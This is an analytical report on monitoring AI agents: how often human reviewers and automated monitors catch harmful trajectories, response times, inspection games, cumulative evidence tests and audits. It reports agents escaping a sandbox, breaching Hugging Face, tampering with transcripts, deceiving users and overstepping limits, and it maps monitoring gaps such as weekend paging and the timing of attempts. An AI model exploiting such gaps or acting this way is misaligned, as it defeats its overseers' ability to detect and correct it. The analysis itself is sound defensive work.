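The best direct evidence of how well people judge agents comes from experts who label one action at a time. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,897 tool calls by agents doing security tests, on tasks designed to tempt them beyond what the user had authorised. Professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, marked 7.7% of the calls as violations. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. From this agreement, Caldwell and colleagues derive an expert reference point of 0.78 for the F1 score, which corresponds to 78% precision and a 78% catch rate if the two are equal.

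So even specialists disagree about a good part of the harm, even though these specialists had no backlog and saw one violation in every 13 calls. They did better than the AI judges, the best of which reached 0.66. The judges caught almost nothing when they saw only a general policy and the proposed call, without the user's request. A human reviewer who doesn't know what the user asked for would presumably have the same trouble.

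Reading an AI model's reasoning can be harder still. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, showed seven computer science graduate students 60 harmful requests with a model's reasoning about each, and asked them to predict whether the model would refuse or comply. The students did worse than a simple classifier that used the model's internal activity, partly because the reasoning sometimes described a request as illegal just before the model complied.

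Chan and colleagues also showed some of the students 100 labelled examples, and those students did worse than the others. In interviews afterwards, they appeared to have picked up superficial cues, such as the length of the reasoning. One said that studying the examples properly would have taken 20 hours, or 12 minutes each. Seven students are a tiny sample, and a company's reviewers usually get to see what the agent did next, but the result is still a reason not to assume that studying past cases will make someone a good reviewer.

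*Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (Kale et al., 2025) found that sending human reviewers only the cases a monitor had already flagged raised the catch rate by about 15% at a 1% false-positive rate.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gives an idea of what review involves when there are many long transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who report it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to review, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Spending even half an hour on each transcript, which would be far too little, would take 650 hours.

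They therefore delegated much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents", at a cost of roughly $400,000 in model usage. One of their AI classifiers was so bad at distinguishing two kinds of cheating that they merged the categories. The investigators themselves at first mistook a recurring word in the messages for a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Agents had also tampered with about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, making them inaccurate in places.

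People can guard against an AI reviewer's mistakes by checking a sample of its verdicts by hand, but a small sample reveals little about how often the reviewer is wrong. If people check 30 verdicts and find no mistakes, the error rate could still be almost 10%. If the reviewer has cleared thousands of harmless trajectories and three harmful ones, a random check of 30 will almost certainly miss all three.

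### What the remedies cost

A second reviewer for every flag sounds like an easy improvement. As with two monitors, two people who each recognise 80% of harmful trajectories would together catch 96% if their mistakes were independent. They rarely are, because both people read the same misleading transcript. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, the figure is 88%:

1 − (0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 88%.

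The second reading also has to fit within the same 100 hours, so the company can review 100 trajectories instead of 200. In the running example, the share of harm that reaches reviewers falls from 17% to 13%. Even with independent reviewers, the company catches less harm than before, about 12.7% instead of 13.8%. A second reading makes sense for the few trajectories that the first reviewer finds doubtful, but not for every trajectory.

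AI summaries have the opposite effect. If a reviewer can read a summary in five minutes, 100 hours are enough for 1,200 trajectories, and the share of harm that reaches a reviewer rises to 32%. Reviewers would then need to recognise only 43% of that harm to catch as much as they do by reading 200 trajectories in full. This is a strong case for summaries, and it would be odd for a company with this many flags not to use them.

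A summary can leave out the evidence. The model writing it may repeat an agent's convincing excuse, and reviewers can't recognise harm that the summary doesn't mention. Harmful cases also make up a smaller share of a longer list, about one in 375, which makes reviewers more inclined to judge a case harmless. One sensible arrangement is for reviewers to read the summaries first, then open the full record for the worst cases, plus a few random ones to check the summaries.

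Breaks help with fatigue. When Mackworth's watchers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance held up. European aviation rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of looking at X-ray images without a break. But breaks don't make harmful cases more common, and fewer than one in a hundred of the cases a rested reviewer sees is harmful.

Airports keep targets from becoming very rare by using threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners learn straight afterwards whether they spotted the weapon, feedback they hardly ever get from real work. A 2007 study by Wolfe and colleagues supports a similar approach. The only remedy that worked in the study was a short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback, after which people kept a better criterion for deciding whether a target was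 present while targets were rare.

In the running example, the company could replace 20 of the 200 reviews with artificial cases. About one case in ten would then be harmful, instead of one in more than a hundred. The lost reviews would cost little, since they would be the 20 lowest-scoring flags, and the exchange would pay off if reviewers' recognition rate rose from 80% to 83%. The company would also learn what that rate is, at least for artificial cases. (Testing the monitor and the reviewers together takes more, and a later section covers it.)

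Whether this works depends on how realistic the fakes are. A projected gun looks real, but an invented trajectory may refer to a project that doesn't exist or use the wrong style of file name, and reviewers who notice will learn to spot fakes instead of sabotage. Fakes also draw reviewers' attention to the kinds of harm that someone thought to invent. They can make reviewers more willing to call something an attack, but they won't help them understand an unfamiliar one.

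### How quickly a flag leads to action

A correct verdict can still come too late, so Pramod and colleagues credit only flags inside the harm window described earlier. On attacks split into innocent-looking requests, the best monitor by this measure had a catch rate of 93%, but its first flag fell inside the window in only 50% of cases. For another monitor, the figures were 96% and 17%.

Nearly all of the mistimed flags came too early. Many were on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves, and in one of 21 that Pramod and colleagues inspected, nothing harmful had happened at all. An early flag isn't a problem if people review the whole trajectory afterwards. In live review, however, the reviewer sees an agent that hasn't done anything wrong, clears it, and may be slower to believe the next flag. Clearing the agent is sometimes correct, since most of the models that Pramod and colleagues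 tested as monitors flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the point where the harm would have begun.

These results cover automated monitors on synthetic transcripts, without human review. A human reviewer would also need time to read the flagged activity. If the chance to intervene ends a few seconds after the flag, only an automatic block can help.

OpenAI has published more than most developers about its response times. In March 2026, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, its monitor reviewed the work of internal coding agents within 30 minutes after they finished. The company set stricter targets after the Hugging Face break-in. It now aims to alert people within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags concerning activity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). If an agent has probably crossed a critical security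 boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

That rule rightly makes doubt alone enough to stop the agent, so a reviewer who is reluctant to say "harmful" doesn't have to. Applying it to ordinary flags, most of which are false, would often stop agents needlessly, and OpenAI limits it to the highest-priority flags.

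By late October the alert times had improved, and by mid-November OpenAI had published a figure or target for each step:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The monitor checks the agent | At the end of a turn or when the agent condenses its earlier work; OpenAI is moving towards at least every 30 minutes |
| A highest-priority alert reaches the responsible teams | Usually within 15 minutes |
| The teams rule out a false alarm or pause the activity | 30 minutes |
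| The model stops producing output | At most 35 seconds after the instruction |

NDTV Profit reported the planned checking interval, which applies to frontier training and internal Codex traffic. The interval matters because the outside testers had found that an agent could delay review indefinitely by continuing to work. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the last step, Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November for its research infrastructure. Control Room refuses further requests from a job once a person or a monitor has ordered the job to stop. If every target is met, the longest delay between an action and the stop is about 76 minutes.

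Seventy-six minutes is fast enough to stop some attacks. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. A real case in September is better evidence, because OpenAI ran the replay itself, on an incident that had shaped the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet, and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Neither time would be fast enough to stop an agent that deletes a database in ten seconds.

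The fast response also depends on when the alert comes and where it comes from. According to Diario TI, which summarises OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), false alarms keep the company from paging staff around the clock for every alert. Only alerts from frontier training page people at any hour. Alerts from other traffic page them during working hours, except for internal Codex traffic, where paging is off.

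This policy makes allowance for alert fatigue, and it's probably better than waking engineers every night until they ignore the pager. But it leaves long gaps. Friday at 5 p.m. to Monday at 9 a.m. is 64 hours, more than twice the warning time in the replay. The attack on Hugging Face started on Saturday, 11 July, and came from an evaluation, which on a literal reading of the policy could page people only in working hours. Diario TI adds that OpenAI is building a safeguard that will pause the activity automatically if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. That would close the gap for critical alerts, but it would also stop some harmless work overnight.

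### Review in the running example

In the running example, about 17% of harmful trajectories get as far as a reviewer. Suppose that the reviewers recognise 80% of these in time to act. The end-to-end catch rate is then

17% × 80% ≈ 14%,

or 1.4 of the ten harmful trajectories each month. The 80% is an assumption, though it is close to the agreement among Caldwell and colleagues' penetration testers. It has to cover both mistakes and delays. For example, reviewers might judge 90% of the harmful cases correctly and reach 89% of those in time. If they recognised only half, perhaps because harmful cases are so rare among the flags, the end-to-end rate would be about 9%.

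How much time reviewers have depends on the harm. If an agent plants a bug that will not reach customers for a month, a verdict after three days is soon enough, and 80% may be realistic. If the harm is complete within an hour of the flag, a reviewer has to be at work when the flag arrives. A reviewer who works 160 of the 720 hours in a month is there for 22% of the flags from agents that run around the clock. Even if this reviewer starts on each flag at once and never makes a mistake, the company would stop less than 4% of such harm.

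## Repeated attempts across many episodes

An end-to-end catch rate of 14% applies to a single harmful trajectory. An agent that keeps trying gives the company a fresh chance to catch it each time. If the company catches each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one catch in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 14%, ten attempts give a 78% chance of at least one catch, and twenty give 95%. This is much better than the single-attempt figure, but every attempt before the first catch succeeds. If the agent continues until the company catches it, the average number of successes is

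(1 − p) / p,

which is about six at 14%.

| Catch rate per attempt | Chance of at least one catch in ten attempts | Average successes before the first catch |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (laboratory) | Over 99.99% | 0.25 |
| 35% (threshold raised to fit the audit budget) | 99% | 1.9 |
| 14% (end to end) | 78% | 6.1 |
| 1.6% (flags picked at random) | 15% | 62 |

The catch rate falls by a factor of less than six between the laboratory and the deployment, but the number of successes before the first catch rises about 25-fold.

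### What happens after a catch

Anthropic uses this kind of reasoning in its August 2026 Risk Report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, breaks the argument into four steps. A model that set out to do serious harm would probably try many times, many of those attempts would fall in monitored traffic, Anthropic would probably detect at least one, and it would then probably prevent the harm. Anthropic applies the argument only to reversible harms from internal use, and excludes "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model puts less than full effort into safety research.

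The restriction to reversible harms is necessary. Suppose each successful attempt has a probability d of causing a catastrophe that nobody can undo. The chance that the catastrophe comes before the first catch is

d(1 − p) / (p + d(1 − p)).

If each uncaught attempt has a 10% chance (d) of causing a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe before the first catch is 2.4% at the laboratory catch rate and 38% at a catch rate of 14%. If one success is enough for a catastrophe, only the first attempt matters, and at the 14% catch rate it succeeds 86% of the time.

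A catch also has to change what the company does. Ending one session doesn't stop other copies of the same model, which may behave the same way tomorrow. If the company treats half of its catches as isolated mistakes and carries on, the useful catch rate is 7%, and on average about 13 attempts succeed before a catch that stops them. This is one reason thezvi is sceptical and doubts that the dangerous kind of misalignment would look different from the kinds Anthropic already detects and tolerates. The objection is strong because agents overstep their instructions so often that no company withdraws a model each time, and staff could easily mistake a real sabotage attempt for another routine case.

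There is better evidence that companies could shut down harmful agents once they understood the problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its Frontier Risk Report, a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

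### Correlated misses

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that one escape doesn't make the next more likely. Take a company that catches half of all attempts. If every attempt has the same independent 50% chance, all ten escape about 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that half of the agents are clumsy and the company catches 95% of their attempts, while the other half are subtle and it catches 5%. The average is still 50%, but the chance that all ten attempts by one agent escape is

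0.5 × 0.05¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 30%.

Nearly all of that 30% comes from the subtle agents. An agent that has gone uncaught ten times is therefore almost certainly subtle, so the company's chance of catching its eleventh attempt is about 5%.

The same thing can happen at lower catch rates. In the running example, the 14% could be an average over two kinds of agent, where the company catches 62% of attempts by one agent in five and 2% of attempts by the rest. The company would then have a 35% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts by an agent picked at random, instead of 78%.

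Some correlation of this sort is hard to avoid because copies of one model have the same habits, and the company usually uses the same monitor to check all their work. If the monitor accepts a bad excuse once, it will probably accept it the next hundred times. A thousand episodes can amount to little more than one test of whether the monitor has a particular blind spot.

Later stages of review can add to the problem. According to thezvi, the second stage of Anthropic's monitoring cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives. If the second stage discards true positives at random, a reviewer would eventually see one of an agent's repeated attempts, but not if that stage always discards that kind of attempt.

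A company can reduce the correlation by changing its monitor from time to time or running a new monitor over old transcripts. A model from a different developer is less likely to share the old monitor's blind spots than a newer version of the old monitor is. More attempts don't raise the chance of detection when the catch rate on them is zero.

### Agents that choose when to act

Even when a company monitors all of its agents' work, the average catch rate overstates how often the company would catch an agent that can choose when to misbehave.

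Suppose the company would catch 27% of attempts in half of its work and 1% in the other half, for an average of 14%. An agent that makes attempts at random across the work faces that average. If the agent can tell the two halves apart perfectly, it makes attempts only in the second, and the company has a 10% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. An agent that judges correctly only three times out of four would still nearly halve the catch rate, to 7.5%, and the company would have a 54% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts.

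An agent that waits for a good opportunity also makes fewer attempts, and thezvi thinks the first attempt might come well after models become capable of one. The company then has fewer attempts to catch and is less likely to catch each one.

Current agents may not be good at choosing when to act. In METR's tests, they did significantly worse on challenges that required stealth, strategic judgement or predicting what an adversary would do than on engineering work that is easy to check. An agent with wrong beliefs about monitoring could even choose worse occasions than it would by picking at random. But companies can't assume that future models will have the same weaknesses.

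### The inspection game

Game theory can be used to analyse an opponent who chooses when to act. In the 1960s, researchers working on arms control studied how an inspector who could make only a few visits could deter a country from secretly breaking a treaty. In Melvin Dresher's version, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. The country can break the treaty in at most one period, and it sees each inspection as it happens.

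*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) presents inspection problems as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. Unlike in an ordinary test, the party being inspected responds to the test, so the inspector has to choose a strategy that works well even against that party's best reply.

The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. The inspector gets 1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none, and the violator gets the opposite. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period. These are the inspector's payoffs, depending on what both sides do in the first period:

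| | Violator acts first | Violator waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks first | 1 | −1 |
| Inspector saves the inspection | −1 | 0 |

The payoffs in the right-hand column depend on the second period. If the inspector has already used the inspection, the violator can safely act, so the inspector gets −1. If the inspector has saved it, the inspector will certainly check, so the violator does nothing and the payoff is 0.

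Let p be the probability that the inspector checks first.

1. If the violator acts first, the inspector gets p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average.
2. If the violator waits, the inspector gets −p on average.
3. The inspector does best against a clever opponent by making these equal, so 2p − 1 = −p and p = 1/3.
4. The value of the game is the payoff at that point, −1/3.

The inspector should therefore inspect in the first period only a third of the time. If the inspector did so half the time, the violator would always wait, and the inspector's average payoff would fall to −1/2. The drawback of inspecting early is that the violator then knows there will be no inspection in the second period.

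The violator's best strategy is also to act first with probability 1/3. When both sides use their best strategies, the inspector catches a violation one time in nine and misses one four times in nine, and no violation occurs the other four times. If the violator couldn't see whether the inspection had been used, the inspector could toss a coin to decide when to inspect, which would raise the value of the game by a third of a point, to 0.

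With n periods, m inspections and at most one violation, the value is

−C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)],

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. Ten periods with one inspection have a value of −0.82, and ten with five inspections have a value of −0.20.

An agent may attempt more than one violation, which Dresher's basic game doesn't allow. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) solves a version with several violations of different value, such as thefts that add up to enough nuclear material for a bomb. The game ends at the first catch. The inspector's best strategy depends only on how many periods and inspections remain, so the inspector doesn't need to know whether earlier violations went undetected. This is useful for AI companies because they don't have that information.

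### Which assumptions fit AI agents

A limit on the number of inspections is realistic for human review, since the company in the running example can read only 200 of a million trajectories. It is less realistic for automated monitoring, because a company may monitor every trajectory if it can afford to.

The assumption that the violator sees each inspection is mostly too pessimistic. An agent usually starts an episode with no memory of earlier ones and no record of which transcripts people read. However, it might learn about monitoring from its training data or from documents it can access. Thezvi reports that Anthropic acknowledges that an AI that knows enough about its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in Anthropic's coverage. The suggested remedy, which also follows from the game, is to give every output a small random chance of being monitored, however harmless it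 looks.

The assumption of perfect inspection is a much worse fit, and it makes the defender's position look better than it is. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes later games that include false alarms and missed violations. Suppose that an inspection in the two-period game catches a violation with probability c. A violation during an inspection is then worth 2c − 1 to the inspector. If c is below 50%, this value is negative, and the violator would gain on average from acting even when certain of an inspection. At a catch rate of 14%, the threat of getting caught deters only an agent that dislikes getting caught more than six times as much as it values success.

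That sentence assumes an agent with stable preferences that weighs success against the consequences of being caught. An agent that cuts corners because a test keeps failing may not do this, and if it doesn't, a plain average over its tasks is a better guide than game theory.

Unlike the inspector in the basic game, a company can announce a random inspection policy and commit to it. von Stengel shows that when a caught violation is bad for both sides, an inspector does better by committing to the same random schedule, because the other side then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. A company would rather prevent sabotage than catch it. But an announcement deters an agent only if the agent knows about it, believes it and takes it into account, and the company has to keep inspecting even after years without a catch.

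### Adding up weak evidence

So far, we have assumed that an attempt gives the defender no evidence unless it is caught. But a defender can also combine scores that are each too low to justify a review. Forty slightly suspicious trajectories in a row from the same project might be strong evidence, even though one is weak evidence.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, does this. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for factory inspection, where a machine that drifts slightly out of adjustment may produce no single item that looks wrong. Applied to agents, it works as follows:

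1. Group the episodes that might share an aim, for example by project or user.
2. Put the monitor's scores on a scale where harmless episodes average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1.
3. Choose an allowance k, usually half of the shift in the average that the test should detect.
4. After each episode, add the score minus k to a running total. If the total falls below zero, set it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a limit h, and start again after the review.

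As a formula, with xₜ for the score of episode t,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k).

Here are five invented episodes with k set to 0.5:

| Episode | Score | Score minus 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Harmless episodes lower the total by 0.5 on average, so it keeps returning to zero. Episodes with an average score of 1 raise it by 0.5 each. Resetting at zero stops a long harmless history from pushing the total far below zero, where a later run of harmful episodes would first have to bring it back up.

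The gain can be large. Suppose an agent's harmful trajectories score on average only 1 standard deviation above harmless ones, instead of about 3 as in the laboratory. At the threshold that fits 200 reviews a month, the monitor flags 0.55% of these harmful trajectories, or one in 180. With k = 0.5 and h = 9, a standard approximation gives an alarm after 18 such episodes on average. Harmless episodes cause a false alarm about once in 50,000, or 20 times a month in the running example. If reviewers read ten trajectories per alarm, they still read 200 a month.

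This result depends on the company grouping the right episodes together. If only one episode in ten in the group is harmful, the average rises by 0.1, which is less than the allowance, and this version of the test could take thousands of episodes to raise an alarm. A version tuned for the smaller shift, with the same false-alarm rate, takes roughly 900 episodes, 90 of them harmful. That is still better than one in 180, but only about one of the ten trajectories that reviewers then read would be harmful.

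Harmless work that always looks slightly suspicious is a harder problem. If the harmless trajectories in a server-administration project average 0.6, the first version of the test raises a false alarm about every 58 episodes instead of every 50,000, because it adds up harmless oddities just as it adds up signs of harm. The company can compare each project with its own past, but then an agent that has misbehaved from the start looks normal. Comparing each project with similar ones avoids this, provided that the same model isn't misbehaving in all of them.

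Every extra grouping adds false alarms. A company that runs the test by project, by user and by model version will have up to three times as many as it would with one grouping. It has to raise the limit to compensate, which delays detection.

### Retained data and privacy

To add up evidence across episodes, a company has to know which episodes belong together. The running total is only one number per group, but the company also has to keep the transcripts, because a reviewer who gets an alarm after 18 episodes needs to read some of them.

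Anthropic has argued for keeping records of model use, mainly to detect misuse by people. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a policy, in force since 9 June 2026, of keeping the inputs and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days. The company argues that espionage or extortion campaigns become visible only when its classifiers can examine many requests together. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, where either question alone could be innocent.

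There is some evidence that looking across many requests helps catch attacks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only this way. That source gives no count of the attacks Anthropic missed, so we can't calculate a catch rate from it.

How the defender groups evidence matters here too. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese AI company Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. That averages about 56 requests per account, or fewer than six a day. A test that adds up evidence by account might not detect anything unusual, so the defender has to link the accounts first, which requires more data about more people.

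Most of those people have done nothing wrong. Anthropic says that its staff can't read the retained conversations by default, that approved reviewers can see them only through a controlled process, such as after an automated flag, and that it logs every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. Even so, the company expected the policy to be unpopular. In its risk report, quoted by Axios, it acknowledged "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't do the same.

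Many customers objected to the data retention requirement, particularly in regulated industries. Anthropic is mostly moving the data in response, although CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes the change as a retreat. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of activity and send any flags to the customer, without Anthropic's staff needing to read them. Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers can use two of the covered models with no retention, which leaves a gap in this kind of analysis.

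The arrangement deals with much of the privacy problem, but each customer's reviewers will see only their own company's cases. If an agent made one weak attempt at each of fifty companies, no company's reviewers would see a pattern. The automated systems could detect it only if Anthropic linked the flags across customers.

A thirty-day retention period is also short for an agent that spreads out its attempts. In the running example, all the agents together produce ten harmful trajectories a month. If these were the weak kind that takes 18 episodes to trigger an alarm, the alarm would come after almost two months, even if the company could put them all in one group. By then the earliest transcripts would be gone. The company could keep the running totals for longer than the transcripts, which would preserve the alarm but lose some of the evidence for it.

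### Whether agents pursue aims across episodes

Pooling evidence across episodes works best against an agent that pursues the same goal in each one. The evidence from 2026 mostly points to agents that are trying to finish their current task. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 likewise concluded that the model had no dangerous, coherent goals of its own.

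Harm can recur without any such goal. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models whose normal safeguards were off. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real targets on the live internet, and 17 of the 19 actions came from Claude Mythos 5 (ai.rud.is). Nothing in this account suggests that the runs were coordinated. The same model sometimes made the same kind of choice when given the same challenge. A defender can combine evidence from such attempts nearly as well as if they followed a shared plan, because they still have a common cause and belong to the same group.

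Agents can also carry an aim from one episode to another if they can store it somewhere. In Anthropic's experiment with a shared memory file, described earlier, a trained model changed its behaviour after several sessions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face sent each other messages, although their aim was to do well on an evaluation. These cases show that an aim can persist across episodes, but not that a model developed a long-term hostile aim by itself.

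METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases that involved both overreach and deception, including five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The agent did not effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence in any of these cases, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch them all. However, the list can't show how common it is for agents to erase the evidence, because those cases are much less likely to be discovered and listed.

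Anthropic still relies on its argument that its models probably can't hide misconduct reliably. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that many of the Risk Report's other claims depend on this argument. METR's finding that agents are weak at stealth gives the argument some independent support.

Bayes' rule shows how much a clean record should reduce suspicion of a model. Suppose a company starts with a 10% probability that its model is hostile, and then catches nothing. If a hostile model would have made ten independent attempts, each with a 14% chance of being caught, the probability that the model is hostile falls to 2.4%. If the misses are correlated, as in the 62% and 2% example, it falls only to 6.8%. If a hostile model would have waited and made no attempts, it stays at 10% no matter how long the record is. OpenAI's months without a highest-level alert are consistent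 with all three cases.

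## Measuring the catch rate inside a deployment

Several of the numbers that lowered the catch rate in the running example from 80% to 14% were guesses, including how much harder real harm is to spot than test harm and how often reviewers recognise it. A company can replace these guesses with measurements of its own deployment. It can use five methods, most of them borrowed from fields such as ecology and epidemiology. None gives a catch rate for every kind of harm, because they all depend on harm that somebody planted or recognised.

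### Seeded tests

A seeded test places known harmful trajectories among real work and counts how many the company catches. The artificial cases in the section on human review went straight to the reviewers, so they tested only the last step. To test the whole system, the seeds have to enter before the monitor:

1. Testers direct an agent to attempt something harmful in a real project, but make sure it can do no damage. For example, it might try to upload a dummy file in place of the real source code.
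2. They start these runs at random times and in random parts of the deployment, including unmonitored parts.
3. They don't warn the reviewers or the people who run the monitor. One or two people keep a list of the seeds and call off the response if it threatens to disrupt real work.
4. For each seed, they record whether the monitor read it, whether the monitor flagged it and whether a reviewer recognised it in time.

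The estimate is the share of seeds that reviewers recognise in time. Suppose the company catches 20 out of 20. If the true catch rate were c, the chance of that result would be c²⁰, which is 5% when c is about 86%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that it catches at least about 86% of harm like the seeds. Raising that lower bound to 95% would take 59 catches out of 59.

The company in the running example would do much worse. With an end-to-end catch rate of 14%, it would typically catch 3 seeds out of 20, which gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 36%. If it planted 20 seeds a month for ten months, the results might look like this:

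| Step | Seeds remaining | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 200 | – |
| Read by the monitor | 180 | 90% |
| Flagged | 34 | 19% |
| Recognised in time | 27 | 79% |

The catch rate is then 13.5%, with an interval of about 9% to 19%. The company also learns that most of the harm is missed at the flagging step, so hiring better reviewers would help little. Measuring each step on the cases that the previous step passed on also avoids the error that comes from multiplying separately measured averages.

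Planting all 200 seeds in one month would be quicker but would spoil the test by making reviewers more alert. About 34 of that month's 200 reviews would be seeds, so reviewers would find harm in about one case in six rather than one in a hundred.

The main assumption is that the seeds resemble real harm. If they resemble only 70% of it, and the company catches none of the rest, the lower bound on the catch rate falls from 86% for harm like the seeds to 60% for all harm. Having several teams write the seeds, including outside teams, should make them more varied, but they still won't cover kinds of harm that nobody has thought of.

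*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a similar proposal called "oversight red-teaming". A company would direct an AI system to subvert the company's research, for example by sabotaging experiments, and check whether its production oversight catches the attempt.

OpenAI tests its monitors on simulated attacks, synthetic transcripts and recorded incidents. According to Diario TI, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than monitors based on two other models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that Sol had an advantage because the company had tuned the monitoring instructions for it. Diario TI gives no detection rates. Tests like these can help a company choose a monitor, but running a monitor on prepared transcripts doesn't show whether it would have received them in production or what people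 would have done with its flags.

### Random audits of unflagged work

Seeds can't reveal how much real harm the monitor misses. To estimate that, a company can draw a random sample from the trajectories that nobody flagged and have people read them. The share that turns out to be harmful, multiplied by the number of unflagged trajectories, estimates the number of misses. The catch rate follows:

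catch rate = confirmed catches / (confirmed catches + estimated misses).

Suppose auditors read 3,000 unflagged trajectories and find no harm. By the rule of 3/n, up to 0.1% of unflagged trajectories could still be harmful, or about 1,000 in a million. The company in the running example confirms 1.4 cases a month, so its catch rate could be as low as 0.14%. The company would learn almost nothing about its catch rate from this audit, which would take 1,500 hours at half an hour per trajectory, or fifteen months of its review budget.

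Showing that the monitor misses at most ten harmful trajectories in a million would take about 300,000 audits without finding one, or 78 years of work for one person.

Even these limits hold only if auditors recognise all the harm they read. If they recognise a share r of it, the upper limit rises to 3/(n × r). At r = 50%, the upper limit after 3,000 clean audits is 2,000 harmful trajectories in a million. r is probably lower for unflagged cases than for flagged ones, since the monitor has already picked out the more obvious harm and auditors have no flags to guide them.

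Random audits work much better for common problems. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to check whether researchers still understand what they are building. Independent auditors ask them to explain, without AI help, work that AI systems did for them. The first three rows below are the paper's figures for how many audits it takes to find at least one failure, and the last row applies the same calculation to the base rate in the running example.

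| Share of cases with a failure | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.001% (running example) | 69,315 | 230,258 | 460,515 |

The number of cases to audit is n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − q), where D is the desired chance of finding at least one failure and q is the share of cases with a failure. The formula assumes random selection and independent failures. If nobody understood 25% of a laboratory's projects, 17 audits per quarter would have a 99% chance of finding one of them. If one trajectory in 100,000 contained sabotage, the same chance of finding it would require auditing about 460,000 trajectories.

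At lower failure rates, Bodkin and colleagues recommend choosing cases by signs of risk, such as a monitor's scores. In the running example, with the harder production cases assumed earlier and a monitor that reads everything, about 4.4 of the ten harmful trajectories each month score in the top 1% but below the top 200. A random sample of 3,000 from the 9,800 trajectories in that range would contain 1.4 harmful ones on average, compared with 0.02 in a sample of the same size from all unflagged trajectories.

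To turn such a sample into an estimate, the company weights each harmful trajectory it finds by one divided by the chance of selecting it. Here it samples 31% of the near misses, so each harmful trajectory found among them counts as about 3.2. It should still audit some low-scoring work, because harm that the monitor can't recognise at all may get the lowest scores.

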